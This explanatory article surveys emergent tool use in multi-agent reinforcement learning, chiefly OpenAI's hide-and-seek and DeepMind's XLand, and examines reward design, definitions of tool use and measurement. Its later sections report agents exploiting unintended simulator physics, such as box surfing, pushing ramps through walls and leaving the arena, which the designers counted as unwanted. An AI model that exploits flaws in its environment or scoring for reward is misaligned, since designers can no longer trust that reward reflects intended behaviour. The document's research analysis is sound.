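# Emergent tool use and experimentation in open-ended multi-agent training

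## What it means for a behaviour to emerge without reward

Most claims that artificial agents have taught themselves to use tools rest on two papers. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, describes simulated hide-and-seek players that built shelters out of boxes, moved ramps and locked objects in place, although they earned nothing for touching these objects. DeepMind later trained agents on a very large family of games called XLand, and *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use and cooperation in games that the agents had never met in training. Both teams call such behaviour emergent, meaning here that training produced it although no reward term, demonstration or instruction specified it.

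### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each time step, set by a rule called the reward function. The policy is the trained network that turns what the agent observes into its next action, and an episode is one complete play of the game, from the initial state to the time limit. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) set $\gamma$ to 0.995 when they trained simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, so a reward a hundred steps away still counted for about 61 per cent of an immediate one. An agent can therefore learn a good deal from delayed reward.

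In a toy game of hide-and-seek, a hider starts in a room with one doorway and a crate. An episode lasts ten steps. For the first four, the seeker cannot move and nobody scores. On each of the other six, the hider gets +1 if it is out of sight and −1 if the seeker sees it, and the seeker gets the opposite score. A hider that runs to the far corner might stay unseen for two scored steps and then be seen for four, for a total of −2. A hider that spends the first four steps pushing the crate into the doorway gets no reward for pushing it, but stays out of sight for all six scored steps and ends with +6.

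An untrained policy acts almost at random, so the hider occasionally pushes a crate into the doorway by luck. The training algorithm compares the reward the hider collects from then on with the value estimate, which is the hider's prediction of that reward. If the hider predicted −2 and collected +6, the advantage is the difference, 8, and the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. It does this by moving the policy's parameters $\theta$ along $\mathbb{E}[A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, where $A_t$ is the advantage at step $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A pointless spin on the way to the crate gets some credit too. Over thousands of episodes, the credit for blocking the doorway remains, while the credit for spins averages out because they also occur in losing episodes.

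After enough training, the value estimate jumps as soon as the crate fills the doorway, before the hider has scored a point. Stooke and colleagues plot this jump beside the XLand episodes they describe. It is good evidence that the network has learned to link a situation with later reward, but much weaker evidence that the agent set out to bring the situation about, since the same jump would follow a lucky accident.

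### Opponents as a source of new problems

If the seeker learns as well, it keeps losing six points an episode until it wanders to the window by chance. From then on one crate is not enough, and the hider has to cover two openings in four steps, a problem that nobody wrote into the rules. Self-play is training in which agents play against current or earlier copies of themselves. An autocurriculum is the sequence of new problems that competing agents create for one another by improving. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), the source of the term, illustrates it with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The answer is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied people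 for millennia.

Competition does not guarantee progress. In a game structured like rock-paper-scissors, as Leibo and colleagues point out, each side can keep countering the other forever without improving, and a policy that forgets how to beat old opponents becomes vulnerable to their strategies again. The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents met only the latest version of their rival, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when agents faced random older versions.

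The idea is older than the two famous cases. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, bodies and control systems together, that competed in pairs for a cube. Some pinned the opponent down, some covered the cube, and rival lines developed counters to each other's methods. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used a method closer to that of hide-and-seek in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), published in *Science* the following year. They trained thirty agents together at capture the flag, and the agents adopted tactics familiar from human play, such as waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The agents also learned to follow a teammate who carried the flag, but stopped doing so midway through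 training.

Hide-and-seek is a clean example of an autocurriculum because the rules stayed fixed while the opponents changed. In XLand, both the co-players and the tasks changed. Agents met co-players from earlier generations of training, and a task generator designed by DeepMind kept choosing new games and worlds, aiming for tasks neither too hard nor too easy. When an XLand agent does something surprising, the cause may be the opponents, the generator or the variety of tasks.

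### Three senses of "not rewarded"

When people say that nobody rewarded a behaviour, they may mean that it was unnamed, unshaped or unprofitable. A behaviour is unnamed if the game's scoring rule does not mention it. It is unshaped if it also earns no shaping reward, which is an extra reward given for an intermediate step, such as touching a box, to make learning easier. It is unprofitable if it brings the agent no additional reward, even indirectly.

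The experiments of Bansal and colleagues show how the first two come apart. In their race to a goal, the score depended only on who arrived first, so walking was unnamed. It was not unshaped. A humanoid that moves its joints at random almost never reaches a goal, so early in training the agents got a small reward at every step for things like speed and staying upright. The full formula was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

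where $s_t$ is this shaping reward, $R$ is the result of the contest, paid at the last step $T$, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks steadily to zero. The shaping usually lasted for 10 to 15 per cent of training. Ducking and feinting had no such help. The goalkeeper in another of their games, by contrast, collected a permanent bonus of 500 if it made a save and had touched the ball, because the researchers thought the result looked more realistic. Nobody should call that goalkeeper's reach for the ball emergent.

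Capture the flag is an intermediate case. The objective was to win, but wins were too rare to learn from, so each agent had its own internal shaping rewards for game events such as capturing a flag. An evolutionary process, rather than a person, tuned the sizes of these rewards towards winning.

The reward formula in the hide-and-seek experiment matches OpenAI's statement that there were "no direct incentives for agents to interact with objects or to explore". Hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them; seekers got the reverse. Each episode ran for 240 steps, and the first 40 per cent was a preparation phase in which the seekers were frozen and no reward was given. The only other term was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area. No term depended on boxes, ramps or locks. Baker and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies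 of tool use, which rewarded learning agents for handling the tools.

An XLand agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise. The goals combine simple relations, such as being near an object, being on it, seeing it or holding it. Many training goals therefore rewarded handling objects directly, for example holding the purple sphere or putting the pyramid on the orange floor. No goal specified making a ramp or moving objects around until something worked, so the claim of emergence applies only to those behaviours.

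Both claims are false if "not rewarded" means that a behaviour brings no extra reward. Building forts brings hiders more reward because forts keep them out of sight. It is an instrumental behaviour, meaning one that the reward function does not mention but that raises the reward collected later. Without that extra reward, training would have had no steady pressure to produce forts. An instrumental behaviour need not raise the team's score over time, because hiders and seekers split a fixed total and the other team may also improve. Baker and colleagues saw the hiders' reward keep falling even after the hiders had found a new defence. The benefit of a behaviour is the difference between the reward a team receives with it and the reward the same team would have received against the same opponents without it.

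Of the behaviours in the two reports, the XLand agents' habit of avoiding conflict with other players comes closest to being unrewarded. On average, it did not clearly raise their return in the game built to test for it, though it may have done so in the training games. The XLand team relied heavily on probe tasks, each written by hand to test one suspected ability. Agents met these tasks zero-shot, without having trained on them, so they could not have learned their behaviour in a probe task from that task's reward. Hiders, by contrast, had millions of episodes in which their own forts helped them earn reward.

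Designers can make a behaviour more likely without naming it in the reward. OpenAI's researchers gave their agents one action for grabbing objects and another for locking them, filled the world with movable boxes and ramps, and gave the hiders free time before each hunt. These choices made it easier for the agents to discover how to build forts, though none of them appear in the reward function.

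### What counts as using a tool

Retellings often conflate the ramps in the hide-and-seek and XLand experiments. Each hide-and-seek world came with two finished ramps, which seekers learned to push against a shelter and climb. The hiders built forts, but no agent built a ramp. The XLand agent had no ramp to the floor it needed. It threw a loose slab against the ledge, froze it in place and used it to get up.

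Whether either counts as tool use depends on the definition. The standard definition in animal research comes from the 2011 edition of *Animal Tool Behavior* by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) reproduces and criticises it. Under this definition, the tool must be an object outside the user's body, either loose or attached but still manipulable. The user must use it to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of the user itself, more efficiently. The user must also hold and directly manipulate the tool during or before use and be responsible for its "proper and effective orientation".

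A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it meets all of these conditions, because it has changed its own position with an object that it placed, but a seeker that finds a ramp already at the wall does not. It is less clear whether forts qualify, because they look a lot like nests. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the 2011 definition, notes that primatologists disagree about whether building a nest is tool use. The case for the slab is weakest on orientation, because the agent fixed the slab in place but a throw had put it there.

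The definition doesn't require the user to understand the tool. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck deliberately left cognition out of their book. A published *Response* in a dispute over whether dogs use sticks as tools makes the same point about Beck's earlier version, which describes how an animal deals with an object, since quite different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. So agents can count as using tools even if they don't understand why ramps work.

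Colbourne and colleagues consider the definition too broad and prefer a narrower category, tooling, in which the user grips the object and deliberately controls its contact with a target during use. They count only 81 of the 201 kinds of tool use in the 2011 catalogue as tooling. This category excludes aimed throwing, and probably also the use of a ramp that the user lets go of and then walks up. Loosening the definition also causes problems. *Robot tool use*, a survey, notes that if any object that serves a goal is a tool, then a robot standing on a floor is using one. The 2011 definition is a reasonable middle course for simulated agents, as long as we don't treat meeting it as evidence of understanding.

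### Five questions for a claimed case

Establishing which behaviours were rewarded requires checking the reward formula and any shaping reward. For agents trained on many tasks, it also requires checking the training tasks as well as the one shown in the video.

Researchers have documented unrewarded behaviours with both measurements and case studies. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked, using three seeds (random starting points for training) to see whether the results repeated. They admit that these measurements can give a wrong picture of what agents were doing, since distance moved does not reveal direction. Stooke and colleagues presented the slab ramp as a case study of one episode, which may not be typical because someone chose it.

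How often the behaviour occurred also matters, as animal research shows. Colbourne and colleagues describe a widely publicised report of tool use in puffins that rested on two sightings and an eleven-second clip, in which a stick touched the bird's breast for less than a second. The bird may have been trying to scratch itself with its beak. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) concedes that the XLand behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but adds that they occur consistently, which only a count can establish.

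An agent that throws objects around may be trying to make a ramp. Stooke and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the agent has a general habit of moving things around when it is stuck, which would sometimes produce a ramp anyway.

The last question is whether the designers foresaw the behaviour. Designers who put ramps and walls into a game are unlikely to be surprised when an agent uses a ramp to climb a wall. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, but it went on for two more rounds. The first of these began with an exploit, a strategy that works because of a flaw or unintended feature of the simulator or the rules.

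## Hide-and-seek: forts, ramps and locked boxes

The first four strategies in hide-and-seek did not surprise the game's designers, who had predicted running, hiding and even forts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). Forts and ramps are therefore good evidence that a simple scoring rule can produce tool use, but weak evidence that training produces things designers did not plan.

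### The rules

The game runs in a physics simulator, in a square arena. Agents can't move the walls and rooms, but the layout changes from one episode to the next. Baker and colleagues used one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. At each time step, an agent can push itself in some direction, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. An agent can drag a box by holding on to it while moving. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

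The forts depend on that last rule. Seekers cannot unlock or move a box that the hiders have locked, so a doorway blocked with one stays blocked until the hiders unlock the box.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase with no reward, and each hider gains or loses a point on each of the remaining 144. The penalty for leaving the play area is 10 points, the same amount a hider loses if five of those steps change from hidden to seen.

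According to OpenAI, each agent receives information only about things in front of it and in its line of sight, and it has a memory that carries over from step to step. Agents act separately but run copies of the same network, so apart from chance, two hiders on a team behave differently only because they see and remember different things. During training, the part of the system that produces the value estimate also receives the positions of objects and other agents outside the agent's view.

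### Why a fort pays

Suppose the seekers have at least one hider in view for a fraction $p$ of the scored steps. Each hider then ends the episode with

$$144(1-p) - 144p = 144(1-2p).$$

In a hypothetical example, hiders that are in view 40 per cent of the time collect 28.8 points each. If a fort cuts their time in view to 5 per cent, they collect 129.6 points each, a gain of 100.8. The fort also lowers each seeker's score by 100.8 points, so the seekers have an equally large incentive to find a way in.

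A hider can spend the 96 steps of the preparation phase pushing boxes around without losing any reward, though it could have used that time to run to a far corner.

Hiders are rewarded at every step, so even a poor fort raises their score. If a single box in a doorway delays the seekers by 20 steps, each hider receives +1 instead of −1 for each of those steps, a gain of 40 points. Hiders can therefore improve gradually, from one badly placed box to a closed shelter. Quanta Magazine describes the scoring a little differently, with seekers losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round. Under that rule, a barrier that only delayed the seekers would give the hiders no reward, and they would have far less feedback to learn from.

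Hiders are scored as a team, so each hider's score also depends on how well its teammates hide. If a seeker sees each of three hiders 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one is in view about 14 per cent of the time, and each hider's total drops from 129.6 to about 103. If one hider is locked out of the fort and stays in view throughout, all three score −144. Because the scoring rule directly rewards keeping the whole team hidden, cooperation among hiders is much less surprising than the forts.

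### The first four strategies

At first the agents move at random. Then the hiders learn to run away and the seekers learn to chase them, but neither team uses the objects much. Running works until the seekers get good at following, and then the hiders need something to hide behind. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) reports that the hiders' reward fell during the chasing phase in a smaller version of the game, with one corner room, two agents on each team, two boxes and a ramp.

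After about 25 million episodes, the hiders in the full game began to build forts. They dragged boxes together or against walls and locked them in place with themselves inside. They had to adapt to each layout, because the position of the walls determined which gap needed closing and which box was near enough to close it in time. Speed was then almost no help to the seekers, who could run straight to the fort and still not see anyone.

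The seekers took about 75 million more episodes to learn to use ramps to get into the forts, which they did at roughly 100 million episodes. A seeker has to drag a ramp to the fort, leave it facing the wall, climb it and get over the top. The reward does not change until a hider comes into view, so a seeker that does everything except the climb gains nothing. Kanitscheider and Edwards point out that agents discover such skills by chance, which is less likely in a larger arena. Seekers also had little reason to use ramps before the hiders had forts, since they could usually reach the hiders on the ground.

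In one episode that Kanitscheider and Edwards illustrate, the seekers used a single ramp to beat two hiders who had barricaded themselves in separate corners during the preparation phase. A seeker brought the ramp to one of the barricades and climbed it. The other hider's shelter was still intact, but the seekers needed to see only one hider to take the point from both.

The hiders learned to defend against ramps only about 10 million episodes after the seekers learned to use them. During preparation, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. They probably learned this quickly because they could already grab, drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same to a ramp. Moving ramps leaves the hiders less time to move boxes, since both jobs have to fit into 96 steps.

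Hiders in the smaller arena instead pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors, so the seekers could reach neither the hiders nor the ramp. A later paper that used a similar arena, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), describes both solutions: hiders either take the ramp inside or push it far from the wall and lock it. "Ramp defence" therefore refers to a result that agents can reach by quite different movements.

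With the ramps out of reach, the seekers had no ordinary way over a wall. They eventually got over by box surfing, which means riding around on top of a box.

The episode counts, including "25 million" and "10 million", are approximate. The three rounded figures add up to 110 million episodes to reach ramp defence, but Baker and colleagues report 132.3 million in a separate test of how training scales. The gap of about a fifth could reflect different training runs or different cut-offs for when a strategy counts as learned. At 240 steps an episode, 132.3 million episodes is nearly 32 billion steps of play.

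The number of games needed also depends heavily on what the agents know when they start. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from a group called MirroS, describes a version in which a pretrained foundation model controlled both the single hider and the single seeker. The agents saw the arena through generated video, acted by writing short programs, and wrote down lessons after each round of five games to use in the next. Hiders were building shelter with movable panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). When one seeker's first leap fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

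The MirroS team cautions against reading these numbers as a direct ratio of efficiency, because its agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools from pretraining. For the same reason, the agents' forts are poor evidence of emergence in the sense used here. Training data made up of text and images from the web almost certainly includes descriptions of people blocking doors and climbing ramps. OpenAI's agents started from random networks and spent most of their 100 million episodes learning by trial and error that moving a ramp was useful at all.

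### How the researchers told the stages apart

Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching the agents play and checking the movement and locking statistics from their three seeds. The statistics are useful because each strategy changes what happens to the objects and when, but a less impressive behaviour could also produce any of these changes.

| Strategy | Change in the recorded numbers | Simpler behaviour with the same effect |
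|---|---|---|
| Forts | Hiders move and lock more boxes during preparation | Dragging boxes about and locking them without closing any gap |
| Ramp use | Ramps travel further once the seekers are free | Pushing ramps around without climbing them |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock more ramps during preparation, and ramps move less afterwards | Locking every object within reach, ramps included |

None of these numbers measures how many forts were finished or how many climbs succeeded. Distance also doesn't include direction, so a ramp that hiders drag ten metres away from their fort looks the same in the data as one they drag ten metres towards it.

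Later experiments used narrower measures. Kanitscheider and Edwards treated a rise in the ramp's total movement as a sign of ramp use, and a rise in its movement during preparation as a sign of ramp defence. The second measure is more convincing because seekers cannot move during preparation, so only a hider can have moved the ramp. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained agents in an arena twice the size and counted the ramps that hiders had locked by the end of preparation. This count shows that the hiders had secured the ramps, but not where they had left them.

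Averages over several seeds can also mislead. In some of Kanitscheider and Edwards's training conditions, only a fraction of the runs reached the ramp stages, which lowered the average movement for the whole group. A reader would need curves for individual runs to tell whether all the seekers used ramps a little or some used them constantly and the rest never did.

The simulator tracks every object's position, so forts could be measured more directly. Researchers could count them by having a program check, at step 96, whether a seeker has any route along the ground to a hider or any clear line of sight. To measure how much of the hiders' score depends on forts, they could let the hiders build as usual, remove the boxes just before the seekers start to move, and see how many points the hiders lose.

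New strategies are hard to identify from the reward curve because it measures one team against another that is also changing. In the smaller arena, the hiders' reward fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built barricades, fell when the seekers used ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against them. A middling score could therefore mean that both teams were unskilled or that both were skilled. Kanitscheider and Edwards note that an agent may score well because it is skilled or because its opponents are doing badly.

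A new skill may also leave the direction of the reward curve unchanged. The hiders' defence against box surfing, unlike their other defences, did not stop their reward from falling. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

Rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use to estimate strength from wins and losses, solve part of this problem. They can show that today's hiders would beat last week's. But as OpenAI notes, they cannot show whether the hiders have learned something new or only improved at what they already did. The hiders' rating would rise whether they had discovered ramp defence or learned to build the same fort in half the time.

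Kanitscheider and Edwards also report, anecdotally, that when a new skill appeared, the value estimate shifted quickly in most situations, while the agents' choice of actions often changed substantially only at key moments, such as when a hider or seeker picked up a ramp. This makes sense, because the possibility that seekers will use a ramp to get over the wall lowers the value of almost any position inside a fort, even where the hider's best action stays the same. Researchers could therefore use a sudden change in the value estimate to decide where in training to start watching. Such a change cannot show that a hider had foreseen a ramp attack, because the value estimate in these games uses information that the acting hider does not have.

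The video and the statistics on forts and ramps support each other well. At about the same point in training, agents on film built shelters, agents began locking boxes before the seekers were released, and hiders became harder to find. These changes are unlikely to have coincided for unrelated reasons, so the footage probably doesn't just show a few lucky episodes, and the statistics probably don't just reflect aimless pushing. The evidence shows that fort-building became a regular part of play, but not what proportion of forts were closed on all sides.

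Some outside researchers doubted the result's importance. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that it was hardly surprising given the strategies agents had already found in the video games Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, argued that hide-and-seek was different because the agents taught themselves to make their own tools. That is a fair description of the forts, which the agents built, but the ramps were supplied ready-made.

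Marc Toussaint, of the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work fits agents to one particular niche, as evolution does, or enables them to handle situations they have never met. The changing layouts only partly address this question. Agents could not rely on a memorised path, but the same generator produced every layout, and the hiders had millions of episodes to practise on them. OpenAI's tests of the same agents on new tasks address the question more directly.

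### Did the hiders divide the work?

Baker and colleagues also report signs that hiders divided the building work. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. However, the number of boxes locked per hider fell to about 63 per cent of a lone hider's total in teams of two (1.25 ÷ 2) and about 45 per cent in teams of three (1.36 ÷ 3).

A shortage of boxes is one likely reason. An episode has between three and nine. If there are six and a lone hider locks four, two hiders would need eight to lock as many each. A fort also needs only a limited number of boxes. Once the openings are closed, an extra hider can do little more to raise the team's score, and locking a spare box in the middle of the floor earns nothing.

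The number of locked boxes also leaves out other useful work. One hider may deal with a ramp while its partner closes the door, so the pair gets more done without locking more boxes. Three hiders may finish the same fort sooner than one, which matters when they have only 96 steps. The hiders could therefore be working well together even though the number of boxes locked per hider falls.

Unfortunately it is just as compatible with no teamwork at all. Suppose that each hider ignores its teammates and, before time runs out, gets to any given box with probability $q$. On average, $n$ hiders then lock a share of the boxes equal to

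$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.72, a lone hider locks 72 per cent of the boxes, two hiders lock about 92 per cent and three lock about 98 per cent. The pair therefore locks 28 per cent more than the lone hider and the trio 36 per cent more, which is very close to what Baker and colleagues found. Hiders that ignored each other could have produced almost the same two percentages, so these figures alone cannot establish a division of labour. The match doesn't prove that the hiders worked independently either, because $q$ was chosen to fit the results and real hiders get in each other's way.

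The shared network makes the simpler explanation of the hiders' apparent teamwork more plausible. Every hider runs the same policy, so none has a permanent role as door-blocker or ramp-mover. If two hiders start in different places and each goes for the nearest loose box, they will usually end up at different boxes and appear to have split the job. Whether that counts as division of labour depends partly on the definition. The stronger claim is that one hider changes what it does because of what the other is doing.

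Researchers could test the stronger claim in the simulator by pausing an episode partway through preparation, moving one hider from the left-hand box to the right-hand box, and leaving everything else unchanged. If the second hider then switches to the left-hand box, it is responding to its teammate. If it continues towards the same box as before, the apparent division of labour came from the hiders' starting positions.

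The best evidence of coordination comes from the smaller arena, where Baker and colleagues describe hiders passing boxes to one another. If each hider simply locked whatever it reached, the first hider would lock the box instead of passing it on. A hand-over could still be an accident, with one hider letting go of a box and another picking it up because it was the nearest. Counting how often the second hider moves into position before the first one lets go would help distinguish coordination from accident.

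## Hide-and-seek: box surfing and other strategies the designers did not expect

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage of hide-and-seek. But after about 380 million episodes, the seekers began getting into the forts again, this time by riding on boxes. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, journalist Thor Benson quotes lead researcher Bowen Baker as saying the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge".

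### How a seeker surfs on a box

Seekers can't move a locked ramp, but they can still walk up it. To box surf, a seeker drags an unlocked box to a locked ramp at the edge of the play area, then climbs the ramp to get onto the box, which is too tall to climb from the floor. The seeker grabs the box beneath it and moves to the fort, with the box sliding along under it, then jumps in. In one episode that Baker and colleagues illustrate, a seeker used this method to reach a lone hider that had locked both ramps and shut itself in behind two boxes and an interior wall.

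This is possible because of how agents move. They are spheres without legs, so the simulator moves them by applying a force directly to their bodies, and it does so whether or not they are touching the ground. The grab action binds an agent to the nearest object. A seeker that grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward therefore takes the box with it. If the push is $F$, the friction between box and floor is $f$, and the seeker and box have masses $m_s$ and $m_b$, the two accelerate together at

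$$a = \frac{F-f}{m_s+m_b}.$$

A person standing on a crate can't surf it, except perhaps by shuffling it along a little. If the person pushes the crate forward, the crate pushes the person backward just as hard, and the two forces cancel. In the simulator, an agent's movement doesn't push anything backward.

A surfing seeker may not need to reach the fort, because its reward depends on seeing a hider. According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker on a box can look over walls while it moves.

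Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as long as all the earlier stages combined. One likely reason is that surfing takes a longer sequence of actions than climbing a ramp into a fort, and seekers get no reward from either until the whole sequence works. Seekers also had little use for surfing while they could still take a ramp straight to the fort.

Baker told Benson that about 4,000 games ran in parallel, and the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days. If random movement gave the seekers a short ride on a box only once in a million games, that would still have happened several hundred times.

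Baker and colleagues' statistics provide little evidence of box surfing. Box movement increased only slightly after the preparation phase, and seekers dragging boxes along the floor could also have caused that. The evidence comes mainly from recorded episodes, with some support from hiders locking more boxes afterward. Counting how often a seeker moved while standing on a box it was holding would have shown how common surfing became.

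### Why locking the boxes did not stop the losses

Surfing requires an unlocked box, so the hiders learned to lock every box during the preparation phase, including those they did not need for the fort. Quanta Magazine places this last stage at 458 million games, roughly 70 million after the seekers began to surf. The hiders had needed only about 10 million games to counter the seekers' use of ramps.

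The new defence gave hiders much more to do in the same 96 steps. In an episode with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has fewer than nine steps per object, including travel time, and must also build a fort. Three hiders together have about 26 steps per object.

This shortage of time probably explains why the hiders' reward kept falling despite the new defence. A seeker needs only one loose box to surf, so hiders that miss even one are still vulnerable. If a team locks each of nine boxes 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it locks all nine in only 39 per cent of episodes. The seekers were presumably also still getting better at surfing. The hiders would probably have lost even more reward if they had left the boxes loose.

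In principle, the hiders could have prevented surfing with less effort by pulling both ramps into the fort, because every ride starts from a ramp and the full game has only two. Hiders in the smaller arena did this with their single ramp. In the full game, it may have taken too much time or needed too large a fort. Training may also never have reached this strategy, because hiders that already locked some boxes could improve gradually by locking a few more.

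Baker and colleagues doubt that the game has room for a seventh strategy, though they had not expected a fifth.

### Leaving the arena and abusing the physics

Besides box surfing, the agents found other ways to exploit flaws in the simulation. OpenAI's September 2019 announcement, quoted by the technology news site The Sociable, described agents using tools "to break our simulated physics". Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* lists four surprising behaviours that OpenAI reported, and Benson explains how the ramps disappeared.

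| Behaviour | What it relied on | Countermeasure described |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground | None |
| Hiders run away behind a box | The world continued beyond the play area, and leaving it cost nothing | A penalty of 10 for going too far outside |
| Hiders remove the ramps | Ramps pushed at certain angles went through the outside walls | In the smaller arena, a penalty for taking objects outside |
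| Seekers launch themselves upward | Running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle threw the seeker into the air | None |

Hiders only rarely learned to run away with a box. The scoring rule rewarded them for staying out of sight, so the flaw was in the boundary. A single 10-point penalty would hardly have deterred them, because a hider that escaped for good could collect up to 144 points. The penalty outweighs that reward only if it applies repeatedly while the hider stays outside, which is the natural reading of a rule that sets rewards step by step.

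Hiders could exploit a flaw in the simulator to push ramps out of the arena. This was a better defence than locking the ramps, which Baker and colleagues count as their fourth stage, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp to get onto a box.

The upward launches were probably errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Physics simulators advance in small time steps, so a moving body can end up partly inside another before the program detects the collision. The program then pushes the two apart, sometimes very hard. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolved programs and creatures, describes soft robots that exploited such an error. The simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, so the robots evolved to have only a few. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between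 steps, the simulator pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated across the ground. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, setting a larger minimum body size and adjusting the time step.

### Trapping the seekers in the food-protection game

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which being seen did not matter. It takes place in an empty, walled arena with three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a central square two-thirds the size of the arena. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gets 3 points, every hider loses 3, and the pellet disappears for good. In each 200-step episode, only the hiders can move for the first 100 steps, both teams for the next 40, and only the seekers for the last 60.

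The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with two long boxes to make sure they could not get out. Baker and colleagues describe two hiders pushing the seekers while a third followed at a distance. As soon as the seekers were in the corner, the third hider fetched a box and began closing the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

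This strategy protects every pellet with much less fencing than surrounding the food would take. If the central square is two-thirds as wide as the arena, a fence around all the food has to be about 2.7 times as long as the arena is wide. A corner already has two walls, so closing off a square pen one-tenth as wide as the arena takes a fence only 0.2 times as long as the arena is wide. A fort around half the food would still leave 25 pellets outside, worth 75 points to each seeker.

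The hiders may never have had a realistic chance of building the large fort. In a related game with three hiders and eight long boxes, food kept reappearing within a central square. The hiders learned to enclose the square when it was a fifth as wide as the arena. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The food-protection game had one box fewer and a much larger area to enclose.

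The designers gave the hiders a penalty of 1 for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase, to keep them among the food. The trap emerged after about $7 \times 10^{10}$ samples of training. Without the penalty, it emerged after about $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ samples, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the trap took about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ samples. If a sample is one time step, these figures correspond to about 350 million, 175 million and 700 million episodes.

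The timing of the penalty helps explain these differences. The original penalty did not apply during preparation, when the hiders pushed the seekers into the corner, but it gave them a reason to leave afterwards. The permanent penalty applied from the start whenever they went near the corner. The hiders then learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. This comes closer than anything in the main game to tool use in the strict sense that Colbourne and colleagues prefer, because the hider holds the box while the box acts on its target.

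The penalty delayed the trap and changed how the hiders built it, but did not prevent it. Baker and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so some of the fourfold difference in training time could be due to chance.

### Inventions or bugs?

In their results, Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of six stages, which they offer as evidence that competition can keep producing new skills. But in their discussion they list it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment, and they call such behaviours unwanted.

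One argument for calling box surfing an invention is that it meets the definition of creativity Lehman and colleagues adopt, which requires a solution to be original and effective. It was new to the designers, and it got seekers into forts. Seekers also used two familiar objects in new ways, climbing the locked ramp like a staircase and riding the box like a vehicle. Joel Leibo of DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that hide-and-seek was a robust example of competition leading to innovation. Box surfing fits that account well, since it appeared only after hiders had stopped seekers from using ramps in the easier way.

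The agents also could not tell which physics the designers had intended. To a seeker, being able to push a box from on top was as much a fact about the world as being able to push it from behind. Human inventors also use properties of the world that nobody put there for them.

Box surfing can be called a bug because the simulator was supposed to resemble the real world. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers saw the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system could go beyond what they had expected in a setting with real-world rules. Box surfing is poor evidence that the setting had such rules, because a real robot that tried it would stand on its box without moving. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) describes the seekers as exploiting "an unintended feature of the game world".

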